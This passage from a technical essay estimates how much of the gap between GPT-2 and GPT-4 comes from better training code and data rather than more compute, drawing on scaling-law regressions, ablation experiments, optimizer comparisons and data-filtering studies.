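A better recipe raises b. To estimate the slope k, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), each with four sizes trained on one recipe. Only the compute changes within a family, so improvements in methods don't distort the slope. The average k was 0.168. With this k, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

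If methods had improved sixfold a year from GPT-2 to GPT-4, double the rate from the 2024 study, A would be about 1,500. Methods would then explain 44% of the gap, and compute would still explain more than half.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which is estimated from twelve models. Using Llama alone gives fivefold a year, Llama 2 alone gives fourfold, and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. Only the Llama 3.1 figure would raise the share above half, to 57%, and Ho and colleagues trust it least. The paper's other methods also give different results. Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure gives 2.7-fold a year at the frontier, which they expect to be too low because this method counts some of the effect of better methods as compute. Matching models of equal capability gives a median of tenfold a year, and an ordinary regression on compute and date gives twentyfold.

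It is also doubtful that the rate applies to earlier years. The main analysis starts in 2023, about when GPT-4 came out, because the authors had results for only a handful of models between 2019 and 2023 and consider those results much less reliable. Progress has also sped up since then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a version of this scale grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

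GPT-3 offers a rough check. When Ho and colleagues include the older data, GPT-3 scores 1.01 on capability and GPT-4 scores 1.62, a rise of 0.61. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and with k at 0.168 that alone should have added 0.71. On these numbers, better methods contributed nothing between 2020 and 2023. With Llama 3.1's lower k, they could have contributed a two- or threefold gain over the whole period. The early scores are too uncertain to prove that methods didn't improve, but they don't suggest a sixfold gain each year.

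### Why the frontier looks different from the models below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether some companies get more out of their compute than others. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Their formula works with the log-odds of the score, ln(y/(1 − y)), because equal steps in compute don't produce equal steps in percentage points near 0% or 100%:

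log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The effect was 0.69 higher in the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) than in the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Ten times more compute adds 0.79, so this progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5.

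The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly pace is roughly 3.5-fold. Extending that pace over 49 months gives an A of about 160 and a share of 35%, close to the 2024 study's result, which came from different years, data and tests. The agreement is a little lucky, because the whole 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024), and the formula shows no further shared progress after that.

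Differences between companies were larger than the shared progress. With the same compute, DeepSeek's models did as well as a typical small developer's would with 2.3 times as much, and Microsoft's did as well as the small developer's would with about 61 times as much. Even among models from one company, after allowing for the date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The training recipe can evidently make a large difference to a particular model.

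At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. They compare the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. After correction for guessing, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
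| Remainder for the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

By this calculation, compute explains more than the whole improvement. The negative remainder means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. But the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from a website, LifeArchitect.ai, and is about 200 times the estimate for GPT-4. If it is too high, the formula would overstate compute's contribution and offset the excess with a large drop in the remainder, as in the table. A figure ten times lower would reduce compute's contribution to about 2.1, still most of the total. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any estimates from that website, compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier.

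The 80% to 90% figure isn't a share of the gap as defined by the formula used here. With a compute ratio of 5,000 and a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, that formula attributes 19% of the gap to methods. Including the difference between Meta and OpenAI raises the gain to about 18-fold and the share to 25%. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, the range becomes 25% to 32%.

The compute needed to reach capabilities below the frontier has dropped steeply. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on the corrected scale had used about 10²³ FLOP. A later Nvidia model reached that score with a fiftieth of the compute. When small developers are included, the drop was close to 8,000-fold.

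These two findings are compatible because the comparisons measure different things. The frontier comparison tracks the highest scores, which developers raised by using vastly more compute. The other comparison fixes a score and identifies the model that reached it with the least compute. If that amount of compute falls, methods must explain the entire drop, even in a field where compute drives nearly all progress at the frontier.

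Choosing from hundreds of models the one that reached a given capability with the least compute also favours unusual cases. Some will have especially suitable training text, and some will have an error in their compute estimate. Others learned from a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, using 3% of BERT's training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level of capability that another model has already reached.

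GPT-2 and GPT-4 were both frontier models when they were released. OpenAI had no stronger model to copy when it trained GPT-4, and it wasn't trying to reach an existing score with as little compute as possible. The 8,000-fold figure therefore can't be used as an estimate of A, though it is close to the 10,000-fold gain needed to explain half of the gap.

### The estimate above the threshold

Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out to measure this kind of catching up. He used models from 2023 to 2025, scored on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them to estimate how quickly the required compute fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted towards the levels he trusted most was close to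 60-fold.

At those rates, methods would explain 55% to 64% of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. No other headline estimate passes the halfway mark.

Critics objected that a few wasteful models drive the result. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed, the next model with ordinary efficiency looks like a breakthrough. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach a score of 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got there about a week later with much less compute. A week of new methods can't explain that drop. The trend line for the compute needed to score 45 falls 30,000-fold a year, while the line for a score of 50 falls only twofold.

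Scher then removed Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the two models the critics had named. This lowered the weighted average from 60-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, so the objection is fair for the average but has little effect on the median. Reasoning models are a more lasting problem because they do better partly by using more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Later developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks in the index.

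For GPT-2 and GPT-4, the dates in Scher's data are a bigger problem than the outliers. GPT-4 is among the earliest models he includes, so his trend lines cover almost none of the period between the two models. Scher also says his figure is for catching up, not for progress at the frontier. The direct count at GPT-2's level covers 2019 to 2023 and shows a fall of about fourfold a year.

Such estimates can depend heavily on the performance level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that in image recognition, changing the target can change the measured pace of progress about tenfold. If the target is easy, an old method can reach it with modest extra compute, so the new method seems to add little. But the old method might need an impractical amount of compute to reach a hard target, or never reach it, and the estimate then attributes nearly all the improvement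 to the new method.

The table converts the main estimates, using 49 months and a compute ratio of 10,000.

| Study | Models from | Yearly pace | A over 49 months | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 70 | 32% |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025 | 3.5× | 160 | 35% |
| Ho and colleagues | mostly 2023–2025 | 6× | 1,500 | 44% |
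| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | 16× | 82,000 | 55% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 60× | 18 million | 64% |

Only the first row covers the years in question. The estimates that come close to half or exceed it use models from after GPT-4.

Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, reviewed the field for Epoch AI in 2026 and estimated that training efficiency was improving around tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. That estimate includes post-training and would put training code's share of the gap almost exactly at half. But Ho doubts that better algorithms account for all of the improvement. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would make the newer recipe a million times more efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better data, and that some of the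 rest appears only at large scale.

The same review also makes a comparison that starts closer to GPT-2, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The latter, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU. Judging by how MMLU scores rise with compute among other GPT models, the improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by two to five each year. At that rate, improvement from 2019 to 2023 would account for 24% to 42% of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

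### What the formulas take for granted

All the rates in the table assume that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The 2024 study found evidence against this. It calculated that developers gained a factor of 1.75 from the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and text at GPT-2's scale, but a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. It also tried formulas in which the benefit of scaling itself improves with time. These fitted the data almost as well as the preferred formula, so the data can't show which kind of progress took place. Ho and colleagues (2025) also assume a constant proportion, for lack of data, but say that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's budget, than at 10²¹ FLOP, roughly GPT-2's.

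*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* compares two measures of the gain from new methods: the extra compute that old methods need to match a new model, and the compute that new methods save in matching an old model. A is the first kind, measured at GPT-4's level, but most of the direct evidence is of the second kind, from small recent models that match older ones. If gains grow with scale, the first measure is larger, so the true share could be higher than 32%.

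Using dates causes a different problem. The 2024 formula assumes that every laboratory has the same recipe on the same day, and a 61-fold difference between developers shows that this can be badly wrong. The error would do no harm if good recipes were spread at random over large and small models, but recipe quality and model scale are probably linked. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that laboratories try out a recipe before deciding how much to spend on it.

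The regression has no measure of the quality of a laboratory's recipe, which can bias the estimated rate of progress. If the laboratories with the best recipes also train on the most text, the regression attributes some of the recipes' benefit to the text. That leaves less improvement to attribute to the passage of time, so the estimated rate is too low. If those laboratories instead save money by training on less text, the estimated rate is too high.

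Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. When the true pace was 45% a year, the estimated pace was 16.5% if recipe quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much recipes vary, which Whitfill had to assume.

The 2024 study's low value for β suggests that the published rate is too high. In the scaling law, β measures how much extra text helps. The study found 0.04, while experiments that keep the recipe fixed put it at about 0.37. The estimated growth of effective text is the yearly improvement divided by β, so using 0.37 makes estimated progress about nine times slower. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months, A would be 1.6, and methods would explain only 5% of the gap.

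Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho's team had already noticed the mismatch and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute fall between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Still, Ho's later review describes the criticism as potentially devastating. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias, because the laboratories would still have chosen how much compute to give each recipe. Whitfill suggests either running experiments that assign compute or recipes at random, or using data in which something unrelated to recipe quality changed how much compute laboratories used.

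## Experiments that change one part of the recipe at a time

Experiments avoid the selection bias that Whitfill described, because the researchers decide how much compute each recipe gets. In an ablation, they train a small model twice, once with a modern component and once with the component it replaced, and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran ablations for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 regression.

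### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach's team doesn't assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. With F for training compute, they define a function f such that these two runs end with the same loss:

old method with compute F

new method with compute F / f(F)

This is the compute-equivalent gain, except that it can vary with scale. If f is constant, the improvement is scale-invariant and one small experiment is enough to measure it. If f rises with F, the improvement is scale-dependent. The A in the share formula is the value of f at the compute the old method would have needed to match GPT-4.

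### Most components save little

The ablations used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text with 20 tokens per parameter. The team tuned the learning rate for each version and compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions achieved.

| Part of the code | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which bends each layer's output | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
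| Position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44× |
| Place of normalization, which keeps the numbers in a workable range | after each step | before each step | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | several | cosine | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | SGD, a simpler method than Adam | AdamW, a variant of Adam | 1.67× |

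The two largest gains don't count toward the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because GPT-2 already normalized before each step and OpenAI had used Adam for GPT-2's predecessor. Adam and AdamW performed almost identically in these tests. Multiplying the gains from the activation function, the position encoding and the type of normalization gives a combined gain of 1.84x, or 6% of the gap.

Even that is probably too high, because the gains don't multiply. Gundlach's team built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule. The separate ablations predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33. Individual training curves, instead of fitted ones, give 2.7. For an even older kind of network, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

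The team suggests an explanation by analogy. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because nothing around it fits. Similarly, removing one component from a modern network breaks its match with the others, and the component's measured value in an ablation includes that damage. Multiplying the published gains of the inventions since GPT-2 will therefore overestimate A.

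### The Transformer's growing lead

The older kind of network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. To see whether the Transformer's advantage changes with scale, the team trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They fitted each set of results with a scaling law whose floor is a loss of 1.9:

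loss = 1.9 + a × F⁻ᵇ

A larger b means extra compute helps more. b was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The exponents imply that this ratio grows as compute to the power 0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093), so it nearly doubles each time compute rises tenfold.

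Gundlach's team extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, and combined three factors:

- 352 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers
- 3.7 for a better balance between model size and text
- 2.6 for all the scale-invariant changes together

The product is about 3,360. The first two factors make up 88% of that total in log terms, and both depend on scale, so the same inventions would have produced much smaller gains in small models.

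The yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a company trains a series of ever-larger Transformers using the same methods, its efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's lead widens with scale, but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers. A regression that begins in 2012, when recurrent networks were standard, can therefore show steady algorithmic progress even in years with no new algorithms.

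### What is left after GPT-2

GPT-2 was a Transformer, so the factor of 352 predates both ends of the gap. Dividing it out leaves

A = 3,360 / 352 ≈ 9.5

share of the gap = log 9.5 / (log 9.5 + log 10,000) = 0.98 / 4.98 ≈ 20%

This is well below the 32% from the 2024 regression and close to what Byrnes's guess of a factor of 10 would give.

The estimate extrapolates far beyond the scale of the experiments. By the six-operations rule, the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so GPT-2 used about 5,000 times as much compute and GPT-4 about 100 million times as much. All the final experiments together took three days on eight V100 chips, a type of GPU from 2017. If the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The conference version of *On the Origin of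 Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930, about twice the latest figure. The LSTM's curve is the least certain part of the calculation, but a comparison that starts with GPT-2 doesn't need it.

The Retro Transformer also only approximates GPT-2. It normalizes after each step and uses a fixed formula for positions, whereas GPT-2 normalized before each step and learned its position weights. GPT-2 was a little more modern than the stand-in, which suggests that 9.5 is slightly too high. On the other hand, the exponents of the Retro and modern Transformers differ slightly. The team treats the difference as negligible, but if it persisted up to GPT-4's compute, the modern design's advantage would grow from 1.33 to about 3, and the share of the gap would be about 25%.

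A bigger uncertainty is the gain from mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. The factor of 2.6 includes a twofold gain for this design, which the team took from other papers because they couldn't test it well on small models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found higher gains, one sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain kept growing with compute. OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4 uses the design.

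| Gain from mixture of experts | A | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| none (GPT-4 doesn't use it) | 4.8 | 15% |
| 2× | 9.5 | 20% |
| 7× | 33 | 28% |
| 20× | 95 | 33% |

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They sorted well-known inventions into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. They classed the Transformer and the mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and rotary position encoding and layer normalization as compute-independent. To estimate the Transformer's gain, they used the translation results in the paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a basic Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a reduction of more than 20-fold. A comparison with a larger Transformer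 gave a reduction of about 50-fold.

They also trained nanoGPT models at two sizes. The compute-independent changes together gave a gain of up to 3.5, which would be 12% of the gap. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. A developer who judged those changes by small experiments would have rejected them. A member of the team concludes in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

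### A single ratio

The factor of 3.7 is the best example of a small edit with a large effect. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger network and more text. For every tenfold increase in compute, the rule made the network 5.4 times larger but increased the text only 1.9-fold. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake to small test models, a parameter count that left out the token lookup table, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of every run.

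DeepMind tested the new rule against one of its own models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. Chinchilla, with about the same training compute, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU, against 60% for Gopher. The loss formula that DeepMind fitted shows what the old balance cost:

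loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. For Gopher's N and D, the formula gives a loss that a model with a good balance between the two could have reached with about a quarter of the compute. GPT-3 used about three times as much compute as a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss.

So changing two numbers in a settings file can make a difference of a factor of three or four. That is more than Gundlach's team measured for all the changes to the Transformer's design since 2017, and it supports the idea that short instructions can matter a lot.

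It gives weaker support to the code-only reading. Model size and the amount of text belong to the training recipe, not to the training code as defined here. Without them, the gain falls from 9.5 to 2.6, and the share of the gap that code explains falls from 20% to 9%.

GPT-2 also predates Kaplan's rule and doesn't seem to have had the problem. With 1.5 billion parameters, its 10²¹ FLOP would have been enough to process about 110 billion tokens, or more than 70 per parameter. DeepMind's formula recommends 1.8 billion parameters for that budget, so GPT-2 was close to the recommended size, although its training repeated the same text many times. OpenAI adopted an unbalanced recipe after GPT-2, and the 2022 correction fixed it before GPT-4. The correction was an improvement over GPT-3, but much of it may only have restored a balance that GPT-2 already had.

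### Do better optimizers keep their advantage?

A few lines of optimizer code determine every update to every weight, so if short code has a large effect anywhere, the optimizer is a likely place. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), using models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Several earlier papers had claimed that their new optimizers needed only half as much training as AdamW. But when Wen's team tuned every optimizer separately, the best alternatives were only 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

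The fastest optimizers, such as Muon, treat each matrix of weights as a whole, while AdamW adjusts every weight separately. But many earlier claims of faster optimizers were due to poor tuning of AdamW, which researchers had often run with the settings from GPT-3's published recipe. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made training up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million parameters, a larger gain than any new optimizer in the comparison provided. If OpenAI had made the same mistake with GPT-2 and corrected it for GPT-4, the correction would explain 7% of the gap.

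Later results differ on whether the gains shrink as models grow. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts the drop to 1.1 with two other results. One is a steady speedup of about 1.4 when researchers scale the settings carefully, and the other is a large-scale test in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports nearly identical scaling exponents for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. On those results, the gain stays the same as scale increases, at 1.55 for Muon and 2.01 for the modified version.

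Part of the disagreement may come from weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a rule that keeps the size of each weight matrix constant. With this change, Muon kept an advantage of 20% to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters, and the advantage grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model also reached a loss 0.04 lower than its AdamW counterpart, though the team chose the settings for both runs by hand. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined another change to Muon's weight decay and found that about 90% of the benefit disappeared at small scale once the older version was equally well tuned. The share that remained grew from 10% to 21% as the models became eight times larger.

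The saving also depends on whether optimizers are compared at equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison with equal data. With equal training time, however, AdamW was ahead on the language models, because the standard Muon implementation spent more than half of that time on the optimizer's calculations.

Muon dates from 2024, so it contributed nothing to GPT-4, but these studies still show that a successful new optimizer can save a factor of about 1.1 to 2. Even savings at the low end can be worthwhile when a run costs many millions of dollars, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, a frontier-scale model, uses a version of Muon. But explaining half of the gap would require a 10,000-fold gain, which would take more than 13 separate twofold gains even if they multiplied perfectly.

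### Code that makes large compute usable

One could object that none of these experiments test the training code's main achievement, which is making very large runs possible. A model with 3.6 million parameters trains easily on one chip, but a run of GPT-4's size produces nothing if it collapses halfway, even if its method was efficient in a small test.

Gundlach's team accepts much of this. RMSNorm and better schedules save little compute, but they make training more stable. SGD came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW in the ablations, but the team could barely scale it with batches of more than 128 text sequences. FlashAttention, a program that reorganises the attention step so that the chip moves less data, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so its benefit doesn't appear in a measure based on FLOP. The same is true of software that splits a network across many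 chips. A mixture of experts also depends on such software. Sanderson and colleagues point out that its full set of weights is so large that it needs a great deal of memory and fast connections between chips.

In its strongest form, this reply makes A infinite. If the old method stops improving at some point, no amount of compute will let it match the new one, so f has no value there and methods would explain the entire gap. GPT-3 makes this unlikely for most of the range, since nearly the same design kept improving with 300 times GPT-2's compute, or about two and a half of the four factors of ten between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Software for large clusters was also more advanced in 2019 than GPT-2's training run would suggest. Nvidia used 512 chips that year to train Megatron-LM, a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody has publicly tested whether GPT-2's design would have kept improving up to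 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A milder version credits the code with only part of C. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that OpenAI could have used only a hundredth of GPT-4's compute without new software. Crediting that factor of 100 to code instead of compute raises code's share from 20% to 60%. How we divide the credit therefore affects the share more than any of the ablations do.

But the same factor of 100 also required chips, money and electricity, and could be credited to any of these as fairly as to the code. It also doesn't support the code-only reading, which is about GPT-2's budget. Faster programs such as FlashAttention would have helped at that budget, but only up to the limit on chip use that Byrnes describes.

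### The scale at which one measures

Even with a fixed definition of code, no single number describes the gain from a scale-dependent improvement. Davidson shows this with two calculations in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). He asks whether AI systems could improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, but the arithmetic applies equally to past models.

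In an example Davidson invented, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain is a factor of about 3.3. The company could instead use the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain would be a factor of 2.5. The first figure includes some benefit that the new methods deliver only in a larger run. Davidson thinks this inflates companies' estimates only slightly, since he guesses that they compare models a few months apart, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

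The two calculations can give very different results for GPT-2 and GPT-4, because compute grew 10,000-fold between them. DeepMind's loss formula and Kaplan's rule allow both calculations for the balance between model size and amount of training text. At GPT-2's budget of 10²¹ FLOP, a well-balanced model matches one that follows Kaplan's rule and uses 2.2 times as much compute. At GPT-4's budget, the factor is about 2,500. Changing this balance would therefore explain 8% of the gap if the gain is measured at GPT-2's budget and 46% if it is measured at GPT-4's.

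The second figure isn't realistic. Matching GPT-4 under Kaplan's rule would have required a network with about three quadrillion parameters, and any developer would have questioned the rule long before reaching that size. Laboratories didn't follow it closely even at smaller scales. Under the rule, a model trained on GPT-3's budget would have had about 500 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as OpenAI used. The waste in actual models, a factor of three or four, is a better guide, and it agrees with the 3.7 calculated above.

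In an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express the problem as a choice between two formulas. The usual one is

capability = quality of methods × compute

Their alternative describes an extreme kind of scale dependence:

capability = (quality of methods or compute, whichever is smaller) × compute

Suppose that quality and compute both start at 1 for GPT-2 and rise to 10,000. Under the alternative formula, better methods alone leave capability at 1, because there isn't enough compute to exploit them. More compute alone raises capability to 10,000, and the two together raise it to 100 million. Taking logarithms therefore no longer makes the order irrelevant, because on a log scale methods get none of the credit if they improve before compute does and half of it if they improve afterwards.

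Real Transformers are much closer to the first formula, given how little the exponents of the Retro and modern versions differ. Even so, the measured pace of progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the MIT results as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, methods would account for 15% and 29% of the gap over 49 months. Both figures are too high for a comparison that starts from GPT-2, because the rates include the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

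The same appendix raises the objection that scale dependence may reflect what developers were looking for. They may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. An invention that helped only below 10²¹ FLOP would have been of little use to a company about to use a thousand times more compute. If compute had stayed at GPT-2's level after 2019, researchers would have had a strong reason to look for methods that work well at that scale, and they might have found better ones than those Gundlach's team tested. Academic laboratories, which have few chips, already do some work of this kind.

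## Experiments that separate training code from training data

The ablations kept the training text fixed and changed the code. Measuring what the text contributes requires keeping the code fixed and changing the text, since published figures for "algorithmic progress" combine the two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three such estimates, with halving times between six and eight months, and points out that only two concern the cost of training a model, while the third concerns the cost of running one.

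*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that most of the measured gain comes from better training text, which would not support the view that code alone explains the gap. Its main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 even though the two have practically identical designs and training setups. Beren credits almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which is also much closer to the tasks people test. Beren also expects that a model of GPT-4's size would do substantially worse on every benchmark if it were trained on text like GPT-3's, even with enough of that text for the whole run.

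Beren admits that this view is based on experience, not detailed evidence. He suggests testing it by training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, with compute fixed, to see how much of the gain comes from the recipe and how much from the data.

### Seven years of code, seven years of text

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that separated training code from training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one openly published "model recipe", starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2. The recipes include the network design, optimizer, starting weights and learning-rate schedule, but no data, so they correspond to training code.

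The 2019 dataset was OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's WebText with about 9 billion tokens. The 2025 dataset was Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which web pages would improve a model.

The researchers trained models with different combinations of code and text at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer. At each budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and text, and they searched for good learning rates so that bad settings wouldn't put old code at a disadvantage. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

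To get a compute-equivalent gain, they took the score that the 2019 version reached at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which a newer version reached it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest code gave a gain of 3.7 and the newest text a gain of 12.0. With a third term for data, the share formula becomes:

code: log 3.7 / (log 3.7 + log 12.0 + log 10,000) = 0.57 / 5.65 ≈ 10%

data: log 12.0 / (log 3.7 + log 12.0 + log 10,000) = 1.08 / 5.65 ≈ 19%

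Compute accounts for the remaining 71%. The researchers summarize the result by saying that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is only about twice code's.

Both gains are probably too high for GPT-2 and GPT-4, because the experiment extends to 2025. The researchers estimate yearly gains of 1.24-fold for code and 1.51-fold for data. Over the 49 months between the two models, those rates give a 2.4-fold gain for code and a 5.4-fold gain for data, or shares of 7% and 14%.

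They also tested whether new code needs new text to be useful. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP they trained all 49 combinations, once each, and fitted the scores with a simple sum:

score = average + effect of the code + effect of the text

This explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes noise as well as any interaction between code and text, so better text seems to raise scores about as much with old code as with new code.

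The compute savings from code and data overlap more than the scores suggest. Switching both from their 2019 versions to their 2025 versions gave a joint saving of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, while multiplying the separate savings of 3.7-fold and 12.0-fold gives 44-fold. Gains in score can add up even when savings in compute don't multiply, because the compute needed for one more point depends on the score already reached. With the joint figure, code and data together explain 23% of the gap instead of 29%.

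Some results are odd. The code of GPT-NeoX, an open model, did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget. A dataset called the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because it includes patents, court opinions and medical papers, which help little with everyday English questions. The researchers expect that programming tests would favour quite different data. One reader objected that the researchers should have compared the models by perplexity, the usual measure for pretraining. But they would have had to choose a test text, and each model would have an advantage on text resembling its own training data.

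The 3.7 figure for code doesn't include the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and text, because every version got a good balance. It also excludes better tokenizers and changes that help only with long texts. Still, it is fairly close to the 2.6 that Gundlach's team found for the scale-invariant changes, using much smaller models and a different measure.

### How a filter chooses the text

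Most of the later datasets in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The main improvement was in how pages were selected. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) studied this on a large scale in *DataComp-LM* by fixing the training code and varying only the dataset. They started with 240 trillion tokens of web text, used simple rules to filter out spam and badly formatted pages, removed duplicates, and then applied a quality classifier.

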